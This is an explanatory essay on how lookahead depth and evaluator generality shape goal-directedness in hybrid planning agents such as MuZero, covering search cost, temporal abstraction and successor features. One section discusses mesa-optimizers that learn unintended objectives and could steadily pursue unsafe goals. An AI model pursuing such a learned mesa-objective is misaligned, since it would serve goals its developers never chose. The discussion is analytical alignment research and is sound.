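# How Lookahead Depth and Evaluator Generality Combine to Produce Goal-Directedness

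## Agents that look ahead a few steps and then judge

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions that change it, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. An agent can choose by predicting the result of each available action and taking the one with the best result, or it can react from habits built up by experience or training. Most capable agents do some of both. They simulate a few steps ahead, stop long before the end, and use a learned sense of what is good to score the situation they would have reached. An agent that does this is a hybrid agent.

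A hybrid agent pursues goals if its choices fit together and keep working toward the same outcome when circumstances change. Whether it does so seems to depend on how many steps it simulates before it stops and how general its judgement is. A more general judgement scores more situations accurately, can score for more goals, and weighs more considerations. Depth and generality can vary separately. A program for a single board game may search deeply with a judgement that is useless away from the board, while an experienced nurse may think one step ahead and judge well across a very wide range of cases.

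### Four parts, and a ride home

A cyclist is about to leave the office for a twenty-minute ride home, and the sky to the west is black. The cyclist thinks of riding as usual or leaving the bicycle and taking the tram, but not of the many other options, such as sleeping at the office. The learned habit that supplies the candidates is the *proposal policy*. To compare them, the cyclist needs a *world model* that predicts what follows from each, here a rough knowledge of how fast rain arrives and how often the tram runs. *Lookahead* means running this model forward, which for the bicycle predicts ten dry minutes, ten more in the rain, and then arrival home.

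The cyclist stops imagining at that point, before getting to the wet shoes or the next morning's trip to work. A quick sense of how good it is to be home, soaked, with the bicycle in the hall takes the place of imagining everything that would come afterwards. The *evaluator* is the part that produces this score without simulating further.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program with the same four parts. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. Its world model is a learned function that takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. A second learned function takes an internal state and outputs likely moves (the proposal policy) and a prediction of how things will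 turn out (the evaluator). The lookahead is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, trying likely moves first and scoring each new state with the evaluator. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

Its world model was trained only to predict rewards, moves and values, so its internal states do not have to match a real board or screen.

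### The value of an action under k-step lookahead

A single formula covers the cyclist and, with some adjustments, MuZero:

Q_k = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + … + γ^(k−1)·r(k−1) + γ^k·V(s_k)

Q_k is the score of a course of action, and k is the *lookahead depth*, the number of future steps the agent simulates. Each step has a reward, a number for how good or bad that step is in itself, from r0 for the first step to r(k−1) for the last. The state the simulation reaches after k steps is s_k, and V is the evaluator, so V(s_k) estimates all the reward still to come from that state. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much, and a reward two steps later counts 81%. If the world model allows several outcomes, the agent averages over them.

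An action can usually be continued in many ways, and its value is the score of the best continuation. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) describe the resulting rule for robots in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, which uses H for k. The robot searches for the sequence of k actions with the highest score, takes the first action, then searches again from the resulting state. MuZero scores each branch of its tree with the same sum, but its branches differ in length, and it averages the results of the simulations that pass through a move instead of keeping only the best.

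Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cyclist plans in ten-minute steps with γ = 0.9. Riding gives r0 = 0 for the first ten minutes and r1 = −4 for the next ten, which are in the rain. It ends with the cyclist at home with the bicycle, which the evaluator scores at 6. Taking the tram gives r0 = −1 for a dull walk to the stop and r1 = 0 for the tram ride. It ends with the cyclist dry but without a bicycle for the morning, which the evaluator scores at 4. At k = 2, riding is worth 0 − 3.6 + 0.81 × 6 = 1.26 and the tram is worth −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 2.24, so the cyclist takes the tram.

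At k = 1 the simulation ends after ten minutes, and the evaluator has to score being halfway home on a bicycle. If that score comes from hundreds of dry commutes, it might be 5, which gives riding 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The tram still gets 2.24 if the evaluator correctly scores the stop at 3.6. The cyclist therefore rides and gets wet, because the evaluator left out the rain that the second step of simulation had included. An evaluator that took the clouds into account would have scored the halfway point at −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4, and one step of lookahead would then have given riding 1.26, the same as with two steps.

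An agent with a perfect evaluator gains nothing from looking further than one step. Deeper search is useful because evaluators make mistakes. In his lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Josiah Hanna motivates this kind of search with the case where the model is perfect but the learned values are not, and notes that searching deeper generally leads to a better choice of action but takes more computation. A perfect model is a large assumption, since a cyclist who expects to be rained on, for example, might stay dry.

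### From no lookahead to full search

When k is 0, the formula has no reward terms and reduces to V(s_0), the score of the present situation. This score does not depend on the action, so it cannot rank actions. The agent must instead choose using its proposal policy or a slightly different kind of evaluator that scores actions directly. Either way the agent is reacting, and any foresight in its reactions was learned during training.

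A trained proposal policy can already contain a lot of foresight. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the fully trained MuZero on the Atari games with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing from the proposal policy alone, and it still performed well. They attribute this to the raw policy having "learned to internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training. Atari scores improved slightly with more simulations, up to about 100 per move, then levelled off, while in Go search helped far more.

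When γ is below 1, the evaluator matters less as k grows. With γ = 0.9, its score has a weight of about 0.35 after ten steps and less than 0.01 after 44. The weight falls much more slowly when γ is closer to 1. MuZero used 0.997 in Atari, so the weight would still be about 0.86 after 50 steps. In board games it used a discount of 1, so the evaluator's score keeps its full weight at any depth, and MuZero uses the predicted value even when a simulated line of play has reached the end of the game.

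*Full search* is the idealised extreme, in which an agent compares all available plans to the end of its horizon and picks the best by its objective. This is infeasible outside small problems. Ms. Pac-Man has eight possible actions, so there are over a billion different sequences of ten, and ten actions are a tiny part of a game. Many planning methods therefore simulate a short, fixed number of steps and stop, with no evaluator at the end. Sikchi and colleagues point out that such methods cannot take account of any reward that arrives later, and treat them as the special case where the evaluator V is zero everywhere. With a learned evaluator, a short plan can still serve a distant goal.

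### Choosing now and having learned to choose

Beren Millidge, writing at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the two ingredients names that have stuck in discussions of AI risk. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) uses *direct* optimisation for computing a good response to a situation on the spot, by comparing outcomes under some objective. Tree search is the standard example. In *amortised* optimisation, the system has learned a mapping from situations to answers and applies it to each new situation.

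A direct optimiser facing situation s solves a* = argmax U(s, a), finding the action a with the highest score U, and does so afresh every time. An amortised optimiser does the heavy computation beforehand. It takes a collection of situations paired with good answers and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until f_φ(s) is, on average, as close as possible to the recorded answer. Afterwards it just computes f_φ(s). The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the large amount of computation used in learning happens once and is spread over every later use. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the method as learning to predict solutions by exploiting what similar problems have in common, and puts the possible gain in speed at many orders of magnitude.

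Given unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to its current problem, while an amortised one ends up with the best possible model of its training data, even if those data contain no good solutions. In Millidge's chess example, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a very large amount of computing, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. He also argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas an amortised agent in unfamiliar situations is only as good as its learned function's ability to generalise. He therefore considers amortised agents "likely much safer overall", though he is openly unsure which kind advanced AI will resemble.

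Agents often combine search with learned mappings because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Search takes a great deal of computation when there are many possible states and actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Learned mappings are quick but limited by their data. Usually, a learned policy gives the search a sensible place to start, and a learned value function lets it stop before reaching the end. Millidge notes that nearly all the successful systems that search, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, work this way.

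In a hybrid agent, the lookahead is direct, while the proposal policy and evaluator are amortised. Training can shift work from the direct part to the amortised part. MuZero, for example, trains its proposal policy to match the results of its own searches, so the policy learns to suggest actions that the program previously had to find by search.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* contrasts habits with planning. Habits take little computation but cannot adjust to a change until the agent has experienced its consequences, while planning takes more computation but adapts quickly. There is also evidence that people plan a few steps ahead and then rely on habit for the rest.

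### The mesa-optimizer, and what its definition assumes

Much of the worry about goals in trained AI systems goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective ..." that the system explicitly represents. The process that trains a neural network fits this definition, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word the paper uses as the opposite of *meta*).

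A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which the programmers did not write and which happened to produce good performance in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to search for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

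The definition concerns what happens inside the system, so behaviour alone does not settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without doing any search, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues expect many trained networks to be collections of well-tuned heuristics that likewise do no search.

When should training produce search instead? They offer a small model. Let P be the total optimisation that training supplies, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations the system must handle, x the optimisation it performs for itself each time it runs, and f(x) the price, in training effort, of a system that can do that much. If every situation needs its own separate solution, each one benefits from

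(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits altogether. Adding a bit to x therefore pays whenever it costs training fewer than N extra bits, and the more varied the world, the more often it will. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of those assumptions matters a good deal for hybrid agents. A general evaluator is precisely a piece of learning that serves many situations at once, so the training effort that goes into it does not have to be divided by N. The pull towards internal search should be weaker where good general judgement is easy to learn.

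Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that steadily pursue a coherent, unsafe goal. They also assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence.

In a direct reply, *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) questioned whether goal-directedness requires search. He distinguished *selection*, which tries many options and keeps the best, from *control*, which has only one path through the world and must steer as it goes. The definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection. A guided missile may model its target's movements and steer by explicit formulae without ever comparing alternatives, so by that definition it has no goal. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before search appears, and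 that a strong controller without search could still be badly misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal step by step.

What counts as search is not settled. Tree search clearly does, but NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that people seldom list candidates and score them one by one. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan has to answer, and so rule out most moves without considering them. A researcher who inspected a network for signs of move-by-move enumeration would miss this kind of search.

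Hybrid agents also fit the definition poorly because, when lookahead is short, most of the score that the search maximises comes from the evaluator, so the agent's goal depends on what its evaluator learned to favour. An argument that begins "suppose the system searches for the plan that best achieves its objective" assumes a fixed search depth and a fixed source for the objective, but both can vary in a hybrid agent. Which combinations of depth and generality produce *coherence*, choices that fit together as the pursuit of one stable set of goals? Which produce *transfer*, the continued and competent pursuit of the same goal when the situation or the route changes, and is the search or the evaluator responsible for it? Language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, or compare many attempts, and it is unclear whether this is lookahead with an evaluator at the end or only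 resembles it. Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous assume full search. Which arguments for that danger still hold for an agent that looks ahead a few steps and then judges?

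## What lookahead depth measures

"Deep search" can refer to how many steps ahead an agent simulates, how many alternatives it compares, how much computing it does, or how far into the future its plans extend. All four usually increase together when a chess program runs on a faster computer, so one phrase is enough. In hybrid agents they often vary separately, so an argument about limited search has to specify which one is limited.

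### Steps, options, computation and reach

Suppose a school-leaver plans to take a degree, find a job and buy a house. This plan has a lookahead depth k of 3, and its *reach*, the length of real time it covers, might be ten years. If a gymnast could plan a ten-second routine as a thousand separate muscle movements, that plan would have a depth of 1,000 and a reach of ten seconds. It would be over 300 times deeper than the school-leaver's plan, but its reach would be about 30 million times shorter.

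Neither number measures how many *options*, or courses of action, the agent compared. A school-leaver who weighs five possibilities at each of the three steps has 125 plans to compare. The gymnast might simulate only one sequence. Simulating one sequence, however long, predicts where it leads but gives no reason to prefer it to anything else.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) describes a program that shows how much these quantities can differ. The program planned with predicted rewards and values, as MuZero later did. On Atari games it looked three steps, or half a second, ahead, with each step repeating one button press for ten frames. In a maze task, each step took the agent to the next junction or the end of a corridor. There the program followed the four best moves at each of the first three steps and only the best move after that. A ten-step search of this kind follows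 at most 64 of about a million possible sequences of moves.

Computation depends on the number of steps and options, and on how much work each simulated step takes. *Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (2026) describes a tree-search program for a problem about grids of points in many dimensions. The program runs 25 simulations per move, and each simulation runs its neural network once, whether it adds one state to the tree or several in a row. Adding several states at a time makes the tree deeper without more network runs.

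### Steps that are themselves long

The school-leaver's plan relies on *temporal abstraction*, which treats a long course of action as a single step. "Take a degree" covers thousands of smaller actions that the planner never simulates. The technical literature calls such a step an "option", a term unrelated to the number of options an agent examines. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to work from around 2000 and argues that world models make long plans manageable by "changing the unit of planning" rather than by simulating further ahead.

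The k-step formula needs only a small change. If a large step lasts τ (tau) units of time, its value is

R + γ^τ·V(s′)

where R is the discounted reward the agent collects during the step and s′ is the state at its end. Oh and colleagues trained their network to predict R and the discount γ^τ directly, so it did not have to simulate anything in between.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a degree costs 1 a year for four years and leads to a job that pays 6 a year, while a job without a degree pays 3 a year from the start. With γ = 0.9 per year, and ignoring retirement, a steady 6 a year is worth 60 and 3 a year is worth 30. If the degree is treated as one four-year step, R = −3.44 and γ⁴ = 0.656, so the degree is worth −3.44 + 0.656 × 60 = 35.9. A school-leaver who compares this with 30 chooses the degree after simulating a single step.

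Large steps also make predictions further ahead more accurate. Each prediction in a chain starts from the one before, so errors build up as the chain grows. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that predicts in small steps with one that predicts in large steps. To predict two seconds ahead, the small-step model needs up to 16 predictions and the large-step model needs one. The small-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the large-step model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds.

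Planning improves too, at least in the tasks researchers have tried. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) uses whole pre-trained policies as steps and reports an average relative improvement of 200% over planning with basic actions on long manipulation and navigation tasks. In *H-JEPA* (2026), planning at several timescales outperformed planning at a single timescale and used a fraction of the computation.

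However, the agent must be able to carry out the large steps. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a layer of large steps to an existing world model and found that an unrestricted search over them often chose steps that looked good in the model but gave the lower layer poor targets. When they restricted the search to steps resembling those in the training data and tuned how long the agent pursued each subgoal, the two-layer planner beat the original by 11.3% on medium-length tasks and 14.7% on the longest version of a block-pushing task.

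*Habits of Mind* (Éltető and Dayan, 2023) shows how a planner can learn to take larger steps. The simulated planner solved puzzles by fitting blocks into a silhouette, and it learned which placements tended to follow one another. Puzzles that took four steps without this learning took three when two of the blocks always went together, and two when three blocks did. The researchers then cut the number of states the planner could examine from 50 to as few as one. It held up better than an ordinary planner on silhouettes that contained familiar combinations, but had no advantage on the others. The planner also skips the states inside a learned sequence, so it cannot notice a better move halfway through. Similarly, someone who plans "take a degree" as one step has not considered leaving after the second year.

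A cap on k therefore does not cap reach unless something also fixes the size of the steps.

### One step ahead with a long view

A shallow search can produce far-sighted choices even when its steps are short. Suppose the school-leaver now plans in one-year steps and looks only one step ahead. After a year of study, the simulation stops at a student who is poorer by 1 and has three years to go. An evaluator that has learned how students' lives usually turn out would score that state at 41 and being in work without a degree at 30. Studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 41 = 35.9, and working is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. The agent has simulated neither graduation nor the better job, but these values are the same as before because the evaluator's score of 41 already includes the value of both.

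Another agent has the same k but an evaluator that counts only the coming year's income. For this agent, studying is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 and working is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, so it takes the job. It would have to simulate 15 years for studying to score higher. The far-sighted agent can still go wrong, as the cyclist did after hundreds of dry commutes. If its evaluator learned from a generation for whom degrees paid better, it will choose the degree when it should not.

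Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that even a crude evaluator can carry a lot of information about the distant future. They computed every state and transition in 155 deterministic game-like environments, including Atari games and small mazes. They then calculated the average total reward an agent would get by taking each action and acting at random until the end. In about two-thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. Although random play pursues no goal, its average results include everything that happens later, which is often enough to rank the first move correctly. An evaluator that had learned these averages would make the same choices at k = 1.

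In the other third, this kind of one-step choice could go wrong, and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, usually failed too. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* of an environment as, roughly, how many steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play from the states it reaches gives a good enough score. It measures how much depth an agent needs if it uses one particular, very simple evaluator, and in most of the 155 environments it was far shorter than the full game. The games lasted between 10 and 200 steps, so the result may not extend to much longer tasks.

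Some environments are also too easy to be of much use for studying search. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) examines a family of artificial game trees in which one step of lookahead, scored by enough random playouts, gives nearly perfect decisions however deep the tree is. The paper treats this as a drawback of the family.

A planner must look further ahead when its evaluator cannot judge intermediate states. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests whether a planner ranks an expert's actions above 100 random sequences when the goal is 20 steps away. With 20 simulated steps, the expert's actions came first every time. With ten steps they ranked at about the 16th percentile, and with five at the 33rd or 37th, depending on the model, where 50 would be chance. On a drawer-closing task, a planner simulating five steps ranked the expert's actions below most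 of the random ones. The score after five steps was evidently a poor measure of how well placed the planner was for the remaining 15.

### Why each extra step is expensive

Searching deeply takes a lot of computation even for an agent that predicts perfectly. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. At every state, one of the agent's A actions moves it along the chain, and all the others trap it permanently in a state with no reward. The agent samples m random plans of n steps each, simulates them with a perfect world model, scores the final states with a perfect evaluator, and picks the best plan.

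Of the A^n possible plans, only one stays on the chain. The chance that the agent samples it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/A^n)^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 sampled plans, the chance that at least one plan is correct is about 0.63 for plans of three steps and about 10⁻⁷ for plans of ten. The model is already perfect, so improving it cannot help. The agent could have avoided the failure by trying each of the ten actions once and scoring the resulting states with its evaluator, because only the correct first action leads to a state with any value.

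Uniform random sampling searches poorly, so practical agents use a proposal policy to decide what to try. Suppose the policy picks the correct action half the time at each step. A ten-step plan is then correct once in 1,024 draws on average, and 1,000 draws will include a correct one with probability 0.62, about the same as for a three-step plan under uniform sampling. A policy that is right 90% of the time would find a ten-step plan in about one draw in three. A bad policy does worse than chance. If it picks the correct action only 1% of the time, it would produce the full plan once in 10²⁰ draws.

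Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, prove a general version of this. Their algorithm always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the plan's length and π is the probability the policy gives to the whole sequence. The number of states it expands before it reaches a goal is at most

d/π

for the goal that is cheapest by this measure. For a ten-step solution under a uniform policy over ten actions, the limit is 10¹¹ expansions. For a policy that gives each correct action 90%, it is 29. The length in the numerator matters because an algorithm that went by probability alone could follow an endless chain of equally likely steps and never return to the branch with the goal. With a learned policy, the algorithm was competitive with a leading general-purpose planner on 1,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.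 *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same limit to language models that search over possible lines of reasoning.

A good policy reduces the computation needed for each step of lookahead, but the total still multiplies with each added step unless the policy is almost certain at every step. Chang and colleagues give this growth and the build-up of prediction errors as the reasons many search-based control programs look only about three steps ahead. Their own program, which they tested on more than 50 simulated control tasks, also looks three steps ahead. Another drawback of search is that it tends to find states the evaluator overrates.

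### Choosing the depth for each decision

Full lookahead takes roughly A^k computation, so an agent can save a lot of it by searching deeply only where that helps. For example, simulating a few movements of a robot arm is of little use when the arm is far from an object but very useful when it is about to grasp it. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) develops methods for choosing the depth at each state while an agent is learning.

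They also use a chain of n states with a reward at the end. An agent that starts with a bad policy and improves it with one-step lookahead learns about the reward one state at a time, working backwards from the end, so it needs n rounds of improvement. Looking h steps ahead from every state cuts this to n/h rounds, but in each round the extra depth helps only at the h states next to the part already learned. Searching deeply from only those states takes the same number of rounds. With two actions, this reduces the simulated steps per round from about n·2^h to about n + 2^h, or from roughly a million to roughly two thousand when n = 1,000 and h = 10.

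Rosenberg and colleagues search deeper from the states where a one-step estimate is furthest from the true value. An agent does not know the true values in advance, so in a 30-by-30 maze the researchers estimated these values by solving a coarser version that treated blocks of squares as single squares. The adaptive method then reached the solution with about as few simulator calls as the best fixed depth, which would otherwise have to be found by trial and error. On four Atari games, it beat every fixed depth from 0 to 3 on two and matched the best on the other two.

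Other programs use different rules. The lattice program extends a line of play for as long as its policy is nearly certain of the next move, so it searches deeply where doing so takes little computation rather than where the evaluator most needs correcting. According to its paper, a long extension may commit the program to moves that were not really forced. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), an agent uses its instructions and current situation to choose how many steps to imagine before each action, from zero to a fixed maximum. The agent therefore has no single lookahead depth, and it is purely reactive when it chooses zero.

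Training does not determine the lookahead depth either. Oh and colleagues trained versions of their program on the maze task with a fixed planning depth, then tested each at depths from 1 to 10. Versions trained with more than two steps did better when they searched deeper in the test than in training. The version that planned five steps ahead in training but learned to predict ten did best at ten. However, the deeper the planning in training, the worse the program did when it could look only one step ahead. Its evaluator had become better at judging the end of a long simulation but worse at judging on its own.

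## What it means for an evaluator to be general

Three kinds of generality matter in a hybrid agent's evaluator, which can be general in one way and limited in another. *Coverage* is the range of situations in which its scores are accurate. *Goal range* is the set of goals it can score for on request. *Content* is how many considerations go into its scores.

An estate agent who scores flats for clients has some amount of coverage, goal range and content. Her coverage is the set of districts where her scores are right. Her goal range is wider if she can score the same flat for a student, a family or a landlord. Content is what she takes into account in each score, which might be only the rent, or also the noise, the light and the state of the roof. If she has only ever worked on one street, she may be able to score flats there for any client and weigh forty things, but her scores may still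 be useless for flats a mile away.

### Four evaluators that differ

| Evaluator | Coverage | Goal range | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every finished formal proof, without error | One: does this prove the theorem? | One: is each step valid? |
| Chess evaluation | Chess positions | One: winning | Several, all about chess |
| Language model as judge | Almost anything in words, with errors | Any goal someone can describe | Many |
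| A person's sense that a plan is going badly | Situations like those the person has known | The person's own aims | Very many at once |

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code, either accepts or rejects a proof. It rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. A site manager who feels that a building job is going wrong may be reacting to late deliveries, an unusually quiet electrician and the weather forecast, perhaps without being able to name any of them. That feeling contains a lot of information, but it may be a poor guide on a kind of job the manager has never done.

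Coverage can extend far beyond the training data when new situations share a structure with old ones. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained an evaluator on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which the agent restacks blocks into a required arrangement. With this evaluator, trained on puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks, the agent solved puzzles with 488 blocks without any search. The evaluator takes in a puzzle as a set of relations, such as which block stands on which, so a bigger puzzle contains more facts of the same kinds. The method did less well in Floortile, another puzzle domain, where it never learned to solve all its training puzzles.

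### One evaluator for many goals

The V in the k-step formula has its goal built in, so an agent with a new goal needs a new V. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) gives the function a second input, so that V(s, g) scores state s for goal g. This is called a *goal-conditioned value function*. In the paper's simplest setting, the goal is a place to reach, and the agent gets a reward of 1 on entering it and 0 otherwise. V(s, g) is roughly the discounted probability of getting there. If γ = 0.9 and the agent takes the shortest route, a goal five moves away scores 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and a goal twenty moves away scores 0.14.

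The function was trained in two stages. The first stage put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then found a short list of numbers for each row and column. Multiplying a row's list by a column's list, entry by entry, and adding the products roughly reproduces the value in the table. In the second stage, one neural network learned to produce the list for a state, and another learned to produce the list for a goal. To score an unfamiliar goal, the agent runs it through the goal network and combines the resulting list with the state's list in the same way. The lists can be short because nearby goals have similar values. Seven numbers were enough in one small grid world.

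In that grid world, the function learned from a random half of the goals and gave useful scores for the other half. Generalizing to a new region was harder. When Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth, the agent scored 24%, where 0% is random moves and 100% is the best possible moves. Most of the gain in the range of goals the function could handle came from goals that lay between familiar ones.

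They also found that the agent's behaviour could reach the optimal level while its scores were still improving. An agent that only has to choose needs its options in the right order, so scores that are all too high by the same amount do no harm. (They do matter when the agent adds them to simulated rewards at different depths.)

V(s, g) takes the goal g as an input, so a person or another part of the system has to choose it. Schaul and colleagues set aside the question of where goals come from, but they suggest that a higher-level planner could choose them, treating "get to g" as a single large step.

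### Changing goals by changing weights

*Successor features* achieve a wide goal range by separating what will happen from how much it matters. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by describing each step with a few features φ, such as food found and water found. A goal is a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward for a step is φ·w, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. For a fixed habit of behaviour, the agent then learns the discounted total of each feature that will follow if it takes a given action in a given state. These totals are the successor features ψ (psi). The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

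Q = φ0·w + γ·φ1·w + γ²·φ2·w + … = (φ0 + γ·φ1 + γ²·φ2 + …)·w = ψ·w

The agent learns ψ the way it would learn a value function, with features in place of rewards. After that, scoring an action for a new goal takes one multiplication per feature.

Barreto and colleagues mention an animal whose tastes shift with hunger and thirst. Suppose, with invented numbers and γ = 0.9, that a goat is standing at a fork. The left path leads in one step to a meadow with 4 units of food, and in another step to a puddle with 1 unit of water. The right path leads to a stream with 3 units of water, then to a bush with 1 unit of food. Written as (food, water), the successor features are

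left: (4, 0.9 × 1) = (4, 0.9)

right: (0.9 × 1, 3) = (0.9, 3)

A hungry goat with weights (1, 0) on food and water scores left at 4 and right at 0.9, so it goes left. In the afternoon it is mostly thirsty, with weights (0.2, 0.8). Left now scores 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52 and right scores 0.18 + 2.4 = 2.58, so it goes right. The goat has changed its goal without simulating either path or learning anything new.

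These scores assume that the goat follows its usual habit after the first step. Suppose it has a second habit of walking through the meadow to a lake with 6 units of water, without stopping to graze. Under this habit, the successor features for left are (0, 5.4), and the thirsty goat scores left at 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.32, which beats the stream. Barreto and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a collection of habits, scores every action under each of them, and takes the action with the highest score. They prove that, if the predictions are exact, this agent does at least as well as any single habit in the collection. It can do better because it chooses again at every step. However, a goat without the second habit would leave the lake out of its scores, even though it could find the lake without ever having walked there if it had a good map and could search it.

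They also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour for a new goal. The shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

where d is the distance between the new goal's weights and those of the nearest goal for which the agent has an optimal habit, φ_max is the size of the largest feature vector, and ε is the largest error in its predictions. The multiplier in front is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99. Any weights are allowed, so the goal range looks unlimited, but the guarantee weakens as goals become less familiar, and it is weaker for agents that care more about the distant future.

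Over 250 tasks in a four-room maze, where the rewards for three kinds of object changed from task to task, an agent of this kind earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies in a different way. On a simulated robot arm, training on 4 target positions also improved performance on the other 8.

If the goat starts to worry about wolves and no feature records wolves, no choice of weights fully expresses the new goal. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some guarantee still holds in that case. If the world changes, for example because a landslide blocks the left path, the goat's predictions are wrong until it learns new ones, whatever its weights.

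Later research made immediate goal-switching a requirement. In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, an agent first learns about an environment, then receives a goal and must produce a good policy "without any further planning or learning". *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) contrasts successor features with world models, which can also serve new goals but need a planner. Serving a wide range of goals does not guarantee wide coverage. In simulated maze tests, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a closely related method predicted higher values as its training data became smaller and poorer.

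### Broad proposals and a narrow scorer

Another design uses a scorer with a single goal and puts the breadth into the proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) improves computer programs by pairing language models with automatic scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a graph puzzle, which is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making any triangles or loops of four. An ordinary search would start with a random graph, then add and remove lines, whereas AlphaEvolve searches over programs that generate graphs. It keeps a population of programs and passes some of the better ones to a language model, which writes variations. Code, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each variation, and the best become the starting point for more. Elegant graphs tend to have short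 programs, so a search over programs avoids many messy graphs that no single added or removed line would improve.

In most of this work, the programs themselves ran searches, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. On 67 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. The approach also works outside Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

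Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as candidates improve, and sometimes struggles otherwise. Proofs are a hard case because a checker only accepts or rejects them, so a nearly correct proof earns no partial score. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proofs in Lean, therefore adds a learned evaluator. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this evaluator as a value network in the style of AlphaZero, the company's program for chess, shogi and Go. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problems that software had translated into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm because they were still valid statements to practise on. Before answering a hard problem, AlphaProof also trains on variants of it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*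 (2026) reports that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Learning an evaluator from pass or fail alone can be extremely slow. In *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2024) combine K separate logic puzzles into one, so that an attempt succeeds only if it solves all of them. When an attempt fails, the learner cannot tell which puzzle it got wrong. If each puzzle depends on a first choice that the learner cannot yet judge, the expected number of attempts is at least 2^(K−1), or over 500 million for 30 puzzles, even when each puzzle is easy by itself. They prove this for a simplified algorithm and believe it points to a wider weakness in methods such as AlphaZero's. Ordinary logic-solving software, which can tell the puzzles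 apart, does not have this problem.

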